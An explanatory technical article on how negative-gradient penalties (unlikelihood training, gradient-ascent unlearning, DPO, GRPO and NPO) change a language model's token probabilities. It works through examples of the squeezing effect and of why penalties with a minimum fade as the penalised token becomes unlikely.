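# Learning dynamics of negative gradients and why token suppression degrades outputs

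## How a language model is trained to make a token less likely

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and most of its training consists of raising the probability of text that people have written. Developers also use training to lower the probability of particular words or whole answers that are repetitive, private, wrong, or worse than an alternative. Researchers call this kind of update a negative gradient. It often works, but it can also leave a model repeating one word endlessly, or unable to write fluently on prompts unrelated to the penalised text. Explaining this damage is a problem in learning dynamics, which Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* as the study of how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others.

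Negative gradients are now routine. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* that open model families such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 are trained first to imitate example answers and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning typically makes low-scoring answers less likely.

### From scores to probabilities

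A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j]

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but this example uses five. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the only possible next words are mat, sofa, floor, roof and moon, with logits 4.25, 3.00, 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are about 70, 20, 7, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 100, gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. Adding the same amount to all five logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

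Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is, and it is low when one token dominates. It equals minus the sum of p(k) log p(k) over all tokens, which is 0.88 for the five words (using natural logarithms). The entropy would be 1.61, the maximum, if the five words were equally likely, and zero if "mat" had a probability of 1.

### One training step

To train on a piece of text, a developer runs the model over it and computes the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-likelihood, and a passage's log-likelihood is the sum over its tokens. The usual loss for a token is its negative log-likelihood, −log p. For example, the loss is 0.36 if the next token is "mat", with probability 0.70, and 4.61 if it is "moon", with probability 0.01.

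Gradient descent then moves each adjustable number a small step against its slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient of the loss. A constant called the learning rate, written η, scales the step.

For the logits the slopes have a simple form. The log-likelihood of a token y is

log p(y) = z(y) − log [sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j]

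Raising z(y) increases the first term at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of p(y), for a net slope of 1 − p(y). Raising the logit of any other token k affects only the second term, giving a slope of −p(k). The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is therefore e_y − p, where e_y is a list with 1 at position y and 0 everywhere else. Shao and colleagues start their analysis from this standard identity. If we treat the logits as numbers that can change freely, an ordinary training step on y changes them by η(e_y − p), and a negative gradient step changes them by −η(e_y − p).

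| Next word | Logit | Probability | Logit change, training on "moon" | Logit change, penalising "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4.25 | 0.70 | −0.70η | +0.70η |
| sofa | 3.00 | 0.20 | −0.20η | +0.20η |
| floor | 1.95 | 0.07 | −0.07η | +0.07η |
| roof | 0.69 | 0.02 | −0.02η | +0.02η |
| moon | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.99η | −0.99η |

The changes in each column add up to zero. Their absolute values add up to 2(1 − p(y))η, so the update is larger when the target was less likely beforehand. The total is 1.98η for "moon" but only 0.60η for "mat".

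Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct token, and the other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by rewriting the usual loss as a reward scheme in which the correct token receives a reward and every other token receives exactly zero. A negative gradient instead lowers the probability of a chosen token directly, and the probability it loses goes to other tokens.

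Other words must gain the probability that "moon" loses, but the penalty does not specify which words gain it or whether they are good continuations. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing single facts in a model, raises a similar concern about ordinary training, that the loss acts on the target's probability but does not control how the remainder is divided. The last column of the table shows that the logit of every other word rises in proportion to the probability the word already had. However, a word's probability can still fall if other logits rise more, and the actual gains in probability are very uneven.

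### Four places where developers push tokens down

*Unlikelihood training* was first developed to reduce repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that when a conventionally trained model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. To the usual loss, they added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already appeared in the passage, except the actual next token. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases. Both versions made the output less repetitive, and the model still predicted ordinary text about as well.

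*Unlearning by gradient ascent* is used to remove text that a model has memorised, such as somebody's address. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, reversed the usual objective by maximising the loss −log p on the target passage, which minimises log p. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text on average. They tested models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Forgetting a few passages did little harm to general ability, at least in the larger models, but forgetting many at once did substantial harm. Working through the passages in successive chunks reduced that harm.

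*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people (or another model) preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for a longer procedure that first fits a separate model of human preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and p_ref for the probabilities of a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The loss for one pair is

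−log σ( β log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)] )

where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that governs how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. In words, the loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. Each step raises log p(y⁺) and lowers log p(y⁻) by means of a shared weight. The weight is one half of β at the start, when the model and its reference are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to separate the pair. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less likely.

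In *reinforcement learning*, the training program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has about −0.58. In the basic form of the method, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a sensible opening line in a wrong answer gets the same downward push as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

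Sampling is slow, so developers often take several training steps on one batch of answers. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio, which is the probability the current model gives a token divided by the token's probability at the time of sampling. Clipping limits the use of that ratio. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, for a token with a negative advantage, clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio below 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling, there is no incentive to lower its probability further once it has fallen below 0.08. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), clipping keeps the model close to its recent version and prevents samples with extreme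 ratios from making the gradient estimates noisy.

Clipping is a limited safeguard because it applies only within one batch. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the token at 0.08 can fall to 0.064 and then lower. If the program takes only one step per batch, every ratio equals one and clipping has no effect. The main *DeepSeekMath* run used a single update after each round of sampling, so clipping should never have taken effect.

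*DeepSeekMath* writes imitation of examples, DPO and GRPO in the same form, as the gradient of log p multiplied by a coefficient. For imitation, the coefficient is always 1. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly treats each method as ordinary training with an adjustable learning rate that can be negative. On this view, the methods differ mainly in how they set the coefficient and where they get the text.

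### Whose text the model trains on

Reinforcement learning researchers call a model's distribution over next tokens its policy. Training is on-policy if it uses text the current model has just sampled, and off-policy if the text comes from elsewhere or from an older version of the model. Ordinary training on a corpus and gradient-ascent unlearning are both off-policy, although the memorised text used in unlearning is text to which the model gives a high probability. Unlikelihood training can be either, since the token-level version uses passages from a corpus and the sequence-level version uses the model's own continuations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) classes DPO as off-policy by default, and describes methods such as GRPO as derived to be on-policy but usually slightly off-policy in practice.

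The distinction affects how likely the penalised text was before the penalty. A model mostly samples answers to which it gives fairly high probability. But Ren and Sutherland point out that in an off-policy dataset, the model may give very little probability to both the preferred and the rejected answer. Penalising such a rejected answer is like penalising "moon", because the penalty pushes hard on words that the model would hardly ever have written.

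### The puzzle

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues test a baseline that drops DPO's weight and reference model and just raises the log-likelihood of preferred answers while lowering that of rejected ones. They call it "unlikelihood", though it minimises log p for rejected answers instead of using the −log(1 − p) penalty of Welleck and colleagues. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a woman who had not answered her text messages, the model wrote "girl" and then "when", over and over. For another, about an accident at a funeral, it wrote a few words about an old woman tripping, followed by a long string of "when". Because the outputs were generally meaningless, the researchers left this baseline out of their comparisons on summarisation and dialogue.

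Nothing in that objective favours the word "when". DPO proper is far more stable, but it also behaves oddly. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of many different answers during off-policy DPO, including variants of the preferred and rejected ones, and none rose. Since probabilities must sum to one, the missing share had to be going to text they were not tracking.

The penalty of Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition, but a closely related penalty produced "when when when". The five-word example suggests part of the reason why lowering the probability of one token sometimes ruins unrelated text, since the penalty on "moon" moved the logits of all four other words. The example omits that a real network computes the logits for every context from the same weights, so a step that changes one prediction can also change others in passages that the penalty never touched.

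## Penalties with and without a minimum

Welleck and colleagues penalized repetition with −log(1 − p). This penalty moves the logits in the same direction as log p, the penalty that led to "when when when", but the two differ in strength at a given probability. As the unwanted token becomes unlikely, the push from −log(1 − p) fades, while the push from log p does not.

### One direction, different weights

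Suppose a penalty depends only on the probability p that the model gives to an unwanted token y. The gradient of log p with respect to the logits is e_y − p, where this p is the whole list of probabilities. A small change in log p equals the change in p divided by p, so the gradient of p itself is p times that list. By the chain rule, a gradient descent step on any such penalty changes the logits by

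Δz = −η · w(p) · (e_y − p)

where the weight w(p) is a single number, the slope of the penalty with respect to p multiplied by p. The unwanted token's own logit falls by η·w(p)·(1 − p), and the logit of every other token k rises by η·w(p)·p(k). Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing w.

Gradient ascent minimises log p, whose slope is 1/p. Multiplying this slope by p gives a weight of 1 at every probability. The unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p) has slope 1/(1 − p), so its weight is p/(1 − p), the odds of the token. Multiplying this weight by 1 − p gives the push on the token's own logit, which is p.

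A third option is to penalise p itself, which has slope 1 and weight p. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this linear penalty on wrong answers when training a model on its own attempts at mathematics problems. Gradient ascent on text that the model has just sampled has the same factor p on average, because the model rarely samples unlikely tokens.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe weighted gradient ascent, a family between these options that they credit to earlier work by Wang and colleagues. It multiplies the gradient of log p for each token by p^α, where α is a constant and p^α is held fixed during the step. Setting α to 0 gives gradient ascent, and 1 gives the linear penalty. For any positive α, the update is the same as for a penalty of p^α/α.

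Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, works on whole responses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained it by deleting the preferred answer from the DPO loss, which leaves

−(2/β) log σ( −β log [p / p_ref] ) = (2/β) log( 1 + (p / p_ref)^β )

Here p and p_ref are the probabilities of the entire unwanted response under the current and reference models, each the product of the token probabilities. The weight is 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β). It starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and falls towards 0 as the response becomes much less likely than it was. A small β makes the weight fall slowly, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches 0.

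In the table below, the first number in each cell is the weight and the second is the fall in the token's own logit, in units of η. The NPO rows assume a one-token response with probability 0.9 under the reference model.

| Penalty | w(p) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p (gradient ascent) | 1 | 1 / 0.10 | 1 / 0.50 | 1 / 0.90 | 1 / 0.999 |
| −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood) | p/(1 − p) | 9 / 0.90 | 1 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
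| p (linear) | p | 0.90 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, α = 0.5 | p^0.5 | 0.95 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 2p/(p + 0.9) | 1 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 2p^0.1/(p^0.1 + 0.9^0.1) | 1 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on high-probability tokens, and when a token's probability p is 0.001, its push is about a thousand times weaker than that of gradient ascent. The linear penalty is strongest at p = 0.5 and has little effect when p is near 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, the NPO weight is still two thirds of its initial value after p has fallen from 0.9 to 0.001.

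NPO also applies a single weight to all the tokens in a response, which matters for longer responses. If training has cut one token in a memorised 20-token sentence to a millionth of its former probability and left the other 19 unchanged, then with β = 1 the weight for the whole sentence is about two in a million, and the push almost stops at all 20 positions. Weighted gradient ascent weights each token separately, so it would keep pushing down the other 19. Li and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, rate token-by-token weighting as more effective.

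### Why a minimum makes the push fade

As p approaches 0, log p falls without limit. The other penalties in the table, −log(1 − p), p, p^α/α and the NPO loss, all have a minimum of 0 at p = 0.

The weight w(p) determines both the size of the push and whether the penalty has a floor, because it is the rate at which the penalty falls as log p falls. Log p has no lowest value, so if the weight stayed above some positive number as p approached zero, the penalty would eventually fall below any floor. The weight of a penalty with a floor must therefore shrink toward zero, at least on average. Gradient ascent has a constant weight, so its penalty has no floor.

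The defect of gradient ascent is that it keeps pushing down an unwanted token's logit at nearly full strength after the token has become improbable. Some papers instead describe the defect as an exploding gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that the derivative of the loss with respect to p goes to infinity as p goes to 0, and conclude that the better a model suppresses an answer, the less stable its training becomes. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, likewise write that gradient ascent produces "arbitrarily large gradients". The derivative with respect to p is indeed 1/p, but training adjusts the network's weights, which affect p through the logits. The factor 1/p cancels there, leaving a push of 1 − p on the unwanted token's logit, which never exceeds 1. Large gradients may still appear later, because a network's weights can become more sensitive as training distorts them,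 but the penalty does not create them by itself.

### How far the logits travel

A vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", is enough to show what a constant push does over many steps. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If training penalises "yes", each step lowers the logit of "yes" and raises the logit of "no" by the same amount, so d falls by 2η·w(p)·(1 − p).

Under gradient ascent, d falls by 2η(1 − p) per step, which is close to 2η once "yes" is unlikely. It therefore falls in proportion to the number of steps t, and p shrinks exponentially. Under unlikelihood, d falls by 2ηp per step. When p is small, it is close to e^d, so d falls by about 2ηe^d per step and e^(−d) grows by about 2η. After many steps, e^(−d) is roughly 2ηt, so d is roughly −log(2ηt) and p falls only like 1/(2ηt).

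Starting from equal logits with η = 0.1, the two penalties give approximately these values:

| Steps | d, gradient ascent | p | d, unlikelihood | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −19 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.9 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | −199 | 10⁻⁸⁶ | −5.3 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | −1,999 | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸ | −7.6 | 0.0005 |

After 100 steps of gradient ascent, the probability of "yes" is about six in a billion. The next 900 steps have no noticeable effect on the output, but they move the logits ten times as far as the first 100 did. A real network can produce such logits only by changing weights that it also uses for other text. Unlikelihood, by contrast, suppresses the token slowly, and "yes" still has a one-in-twenty chance after 100 steps.

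Zhang and colleagues blame this steady drift for the collapse of models under gradient ascent, and they prove a version of the contrast for NPO. Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a model with two possible answers that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model must forget n examples by plain gradient descent with step size η. The theorem assumes that

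- there are at least as many weights as examples, and no example's features are a combination of the others';
- the starting weights and the lengths of the inputs lie within fixed limits;
- the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by n;
- for NPO, η is at most 1.

The theorem bounds how far the scores on the n examples have moved after t steps, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Under gradient ascent, this distance lies between two constant multiples of ηt/√n. Under NPO, it lies between two expressions of the form C√n · log(cηt/n + 1), where the constants also depend on β. The distance therefore grows linearly with t under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO, as in the two-word case.

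The result describes the speed of drift but provides little information about damage to other text. Inputs nearly at right angles barely affect each other, whereas in a language model the harm comes from interference between examples. Moreover, NPO only slows the drift. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that its push shrinks but never reaches zero. They propose a loss that switches off completely at a position once the model's prediction there is uncertain enough.

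The optimiser also limits how far the theorem applies in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, AdamW largely restores the step size. A fading weight therefore helps mainly when other gradients contribute to the update, such as those from unwanted examples that the model has not yet forgotten or from a second loss on text that it should keep.

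### Does unlikelihood explode at the other end?

Several 2026 papers report or infer the reverse problem for unlikelihood, at high probabilities. The loss −log(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, but slowly. It is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 9.2 at p = 0.9999. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, train a model away from the predictions it makes when a prompt tells it to reason carelessly. They argue that plain unlikelihood would be catastrophic for tokens such as punctuation, where the model is rightly confident, because the loss and its gradient would explode. Liu and colleagues report that −log(1 − p) often made training diverge, but they give no figures for those runs.

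Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit argument in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, where they combine ordinary training on correct solutions with an unlikelihood penalty on wrong ones. They calculate that the gradient on the penalised token's own logit is p, which is harmless, but that the gradient on every other logit contains the factor p/(1 − p). This factor is 99 at p = 0.99 and tends to infinity as p approaches 1. They conclude that a full-strength penalty on confident errors would overwrite what the model has learned.

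The factor is correct, but it multiplies the probability p(k) of another token, and the probabilities of all the other tokens sum to 1 − p. No p(k) can exceed 1 − p, so no logit gradient can exceed p. The other logits rise by a total of pη, which equals the fall in the penalised one. For example, penalising "mat" (p = 0.70) in the five-word vocabulary gives a factor of 2.33. The logit of "mat" falls by 0.70η, while those of "sofa", "floor", "roof" and "moon" rise by 0.47η, 0.16η, 0.05η and 0.02η.

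Mu and colleagues are right that unlikelihood takes a step about a hundred times larger than ordinary training would on the same token. When a token has p = 0.99, ordinary training moves its logit by only 0.01η, because there is almost nothing left to learn, while unlikelihood moves it by 0.99η. But ordinary training also moves the logit of "moon", which has a probability of 0.01, by 0.99η, so unlikelihood's step on a confident token is the same size as ordinary training's step on a very surprising one.

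The reported instability may still be real but have a different cause, possibly rounding error. The cancellation is mathematically exact, but a program may compute p first and then 1 − p. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The program then takes the logarithm of zero, which can spread infinite or undefined values through the update.

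A more general possible explanation is that most tokens in a wrong answer are not mistakes. A failed solution of 1,000 tokens may contain one bad step, surrounded by correct grammar, punctuation and algebra to which the model gives probabilities near 1. Unlikelihood pushes down each of those tokens at close to full strength. This is especially likely in the data Mu and colleagues used, because they selected the 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model gave the highest probability and penalised every token in them. That would explain why they needed a penalty coefficient as small as 0.0001.

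Their own test of the coefficient is inconclusive. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% with a coefficient of 0.0001, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. The two larger values did worse than the smallest, but 0.0005 did better than 0.0003, and all three were far below the full strength at which the researchers predict a breakdown.

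The proposed replacements stabilize training by pushing less on tokens the model is confident in. Pei and colleagues pass the unlikelihood loss through the function σ, which turns it into 1/(2 − p). Its weight is p/(2 − p)², and the push on the token's own logit peaks at 0.125 when p = 2/3. At p = 0.99 that push is about 0.01, a hundredth of unlikelihood's. The linear penalty has almost the same push there, p(1 − p). Liu and colleagues recommend the linear form partly because confidently wrong tokens need a strong correction, but its push on the logit is weak for any token the model is sure of, whether that token is a correct comma or a mistake.

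Liu and colleagues also found that the strength of the linear penalty made little difference. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2% with rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for a wrong answer. The penalty may work reliably across this range, or it may do very little. Their formula applies it to the probability of the whole response, and a 200-token answer with p = 0.9 at every token has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, the formula would barely push down such an answer. But they explain the design in terms of confident and uncertain tokens, which fits a penalty on each token separately.

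### Several unwanted tokens at once

With the token-level method of Welleck and colleagues, a single position late in a passage can have hundreds of unwanted tokens. Adding up their gradients, an unwanted token i changes by

Δz(i) = −η · p(i) · ( 1 − [sum of p(c)/(1 − p(c)) over the other unwanted tokens c] )

If the odds of the other unwanted tokens add up to more than 1, the bracket is negative and the penalty raises a logit it was meant to lower. Suppose two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a neutral token has the remaining 0.2. The odds of the first are 1.5, so the logit of the second rises by 0.10η. The logit of the first falls by 0.45η, and that of the neutral token rises by 0.35η. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, identified this flaw. They also object that unlikelihood promotes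 irrelevant tokens, which are neither the correct next word nor unwanted.

The logits of some tokens can therefore move in the wrong direction, but the size of the change is bounded. Each unwanted token c changes any logit by at most ηp(c), and the probabilities of different tokens add up to at most 1, so no logit can move by more than η, however long the list. Gradient ascent has no such bound, because it applies its full weight to every token on the list. With 200 very unlikely unwanted tokens, it would lower each of their logits by nearly η and raise the logits of the remaining tokens by nearly 200η in total.

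Limiting the size of each step does not guarantee good text, because small updates still add up when they are frequent and many of them penalize the wrong tokens. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, first with the token-level penalty and then with the sequence-level one. They had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of what they used for other methods to keep the model from producing large amounts of ungrammatical repetition.

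### Adding the correct next token

Welleck and colleagues multiplied the token-level penalty by a constant α before adding it to the ordinary loss. With one unwanted token of probability p, the combined step changes the logits as follows:

- the correct token, with probability p⁺, rises by η · (1 − p⁺ + α · p⁺ · p/(1 − p));
- the unwanted token falls by η · (1 + α) · p;
- any other token k changes by η · p(k) · (α · p/(1 − p) − 1).

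In the last line, ordinary training lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens and the penalty raises them. The penalty has the larger effect when α · p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, that is, when p exceeds 1/(1 + α). At α = 1 the threshold is 0.5, as Welleck and colleagues noted. The criticism that unlikelihood promotes irrelevant tokens therefore applies to the combined loss only while the unwanted token's probability is above this threshold.

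In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) make the more serious claim that, beyond the same threshold, training lowers the probability of the correct token. They observe that the gradient on the correct token's logit then has a magnitude greater than 1, and that this magnitude would shrink if the token became less likely. Since training is supposed to bring gradients towards zero, they infer that it will lower the correct token's probability.

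The inference is mistaken because gradient descent steps in the direction that lowers the loss, which is set by the gradient's sign, and not toward a smaller gradient. In the formula for the correct token, both 1 − p⁺ and the term with α are positive, so its logit always rises. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.1, the unwanted one 0.8 and a neutral one 0.1, with α = 1. Ordinary training would raise the correct token's logit by 0.9η. The combined loss raises it by 1.3η, lowers the unwanted token's logit by 1.6η and raises the neutral token's by 0.3η. At all the values of α that Lin and colleagues tried, up to 1.5, the correct token's probability rises along with its logit. With a very large α, its probability could fall, because the logit of an irrelevant token that was already likely would rise much more.

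The combined loss does have a cost, which appears when the same word is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose a word that has already appeared is the correct next token in a fraction q of similar contexts, and is the only unwanted token in the rest. Leaving out the terms that concern how other words share the remainder, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 + α)(1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q / (q + (1 + α)(1 − q)). If the word is right one time in five and α = 1, the model settles at a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.20. It learns to underrate repeated words by a definite amount and then stops.

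If the penalty is α log p instead, the coefficient of log p in the average loss becomes α(1 − q) − q, which is 0.6 in this example. Because this is positive, the loss falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training would keep lowering the word's probability, however small it already was, even though the word is right one time in five. With α = 1, this happens to every word that is right less than half the time.

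Perplexity measurements are consistent with unlikelihood training doing limited harm to a model's predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Lin and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and measured a perplexity of 13.2 with ordinary training and 16.1 with unlikelihood at α = 1. Jiang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on the same articles and found a much smaller increase, from 18.0 to 18.9. In both cases the model also repeated itself less.

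## The squeezing effect in a single prediction

A penalty on "moon" raises the logits of the other four words, but three of those four still become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an already unlikely token shifts probability from nearly all the others to the most likely one. The softmax function is enough to produce this effect, and a short derivation shows which tokens gain probability and which lose it.

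### Which tokens gain

When the logits change slightly, the softmax changes each probability by

Δp(i) = p(i) · ( Δz(i) − [sum of p(j) · Δz(j) over all tokens j] )

This is a standard identity. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, splits it into a direct effect, from the token's own logit, and an indirect effect, from the normalisation that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The sum in the formula is the probability-weighted average of the logit changes, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit change is greater than this average.

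For a penalty of weight w on token y, the logit changes are −ηw(e_y − p), as before, and their weighted average is ηw(C − p(y)), where C is the sum of p(j)² over all tokens. The changes in probability are then

Δp(i) = η · w · p(i) · ( p(i) + p(y) − C ) for every token i other than y

Δp(y) = −η · w · p(y) · ( 1 + C − 2p(y) )

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the first formula for reinforcement learning, with the advantage in place of −w. A bystander, meaning any token other than the penalised one, gains probability only if p(i) + p(y) exceeds C.

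C measures how concentrated the distribution is, as the probability that two tokens sampled independently from it are the same. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability, and 1/V if V tokens are equally likely. For the five words it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0049 + 0.0004 + 0.0001, or about 0.535.

If the penalty falls on "moon", a bystander gains only if its probability is above 0.535 − 0.01 = 0.525, and only "mat" meets that threshold. At most one token can have a probability above one half, so at most one bystander can gain when a prediction is this confident. Several can gain when it is less confident. If two words had probabilities of 0.45 each, with the remaining 0.10 spread thinly over many others, C would be about 0.41 and both would gain from a penalty on a rare word. If they had 0.60 and 0.35 instead, C would be about 0.48 and the second would lose probability.

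### Penalising "moon" and penalising "mat"

The formulas above hold for small steps. For a step of any size, each token's new probability is its old probability times the exponential of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. The table shows the results for the log p penalty, which has a weight of 1, with η = 1.

| Word | Start | "moon" penalised once | "moon" penalised five times | "mat" penalised once | "mat" penalised five times |
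|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.804 | 0.992 | 0.597 | 0.017 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.006 | 0.281 | 0.916 |
| floor | 0.07 | 0.043 | 0.0015 | 0.086 | 0.051 |
| roof | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| moon | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

After one step against "moon", the probability of "mat" rises by 0.104, about 13 times the 0.008 that "moon" loses. The rest comes from "sofa", "floor" and "roof", which are all sensible places for a cat to sit and which the penalty did not target. "Sofa" alone loses 0.061, nearly eight times as much as "moon". When the penalised token is already unlikely, most of the top token's gain therefore comes from other plausible tokens, because the penalised token has very little probability to lose.

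One step against "mat", by contrast, raises the probability of all four other words, including "moon", which rises by 16%. Most of the 0.103 that "mat" loses goes to "sofa".

The unlikelihood loss gives a much smaller step against "moon", since its weight at p = 0.01 is only about 0.01. One step takes "mat" from 0.700 to 0.701, "sofa" from 0.200 to 0.199, and "moon" from 0.0100 to 0.0098. The pattern is the same as before. "Mat" gains about eight times what "moon" loses, which is also the ratio that the log p penalty gives when η is small. (The ratio of 13 is partly a product of the large step.)

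For a single prediction with freely adjustable logits, every penalty on a given token moves the distribution along the same path if the steps are small, and the weight w(p) only sets the speed. By the time any of these penalties reduces "moon" to 0.002, "mat" has reached about 0.81. The log p penalty gets there in roughly one step's worth of training at η = 1, while unlikelihood needs more than 200 steps. A penalty with a minimum therefore protects the other words only by slowing down once the unwanted token is unlikely, so that training usually ends before much damage is done.

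### Peaks and valleys

YSS and colleagues call a token a peak if its probability is at least C, and a valley if it is below C. Among the five words, only "mat" is a peak. They prove that the most likely token is always a peak, and that the least likely one is a valley unless all tokens are equally likely.

The distinction matters because it determines the sign of C − p(y), the threshold a bystander's probability must exceed for the bystander to gain. When the penalty falls on a peak, the threshold is zero or negative, so to first order every bystander gains; when it falls on a valley, the threshold is positive, and any bystander below it loses. A nearly flat distribution over a few tokens may have no bystanders below the threshold, but a vocabulary of tens of thousands always has many, because most tokens have almost no probability in any given context.

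The dividing line between peaks and valleys depends on the distribution, so a fixed cutoff could not replace it. A word with a probability of 0.15 is a valley in the cat example, but it would be a peak at a position where many other words each have a probability of 0.05 or less.

A model that trains on its own samples trains mostly on peaks. YSS and colleagues counted peaks and valleys in text that three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters wrote while solving mathematics problems, and found far fewer valleys than peaks. The valleys tended to occur where the model was uncertain about the next token. Off-policy text has no such bias towards likely tokens, so Ren and Sutherland expect penalties on it to do more harm.

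In ordinary training, raising an unlikely token can raise other unlikely tokens too, a result that YSS and colleagues call surprising. It follows from the same algebra with the signs reversed. If the next word in the training text is "moon", one step at η = 1 raises "moon" from 0.01 to 0.043, "sofa" from 0.20 to 0.26 and "floor" from 0.07 to 0.10, and lowers only "mat". Ren and Sutherland describe a positive update as pulling up its target and pushing down all the other classes, and they report seeing this consistently across settings. This happens when the target is a peak or the step is large enough to make it one, but not in every case.

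### Repeating the step

Penalizing a peak becomes harmful if training repeats it. In the table, every other word gained during the first two steps against "mat". By the end of the third, "mat" had dropped to 0.245 while C stood at 0.438, so "mat" had become a valley. From then on, the penalty squeezed the distribution toward "sofa", now the most likely word. After five steps, "sofa" had 0.916, and "floor", "roof" and "moon" had all fallen below their starting values. The log p penalty continues at full weight through this second stage, whereas the unlikelihood and linear penalties lose most of their force at about the point where it begins.

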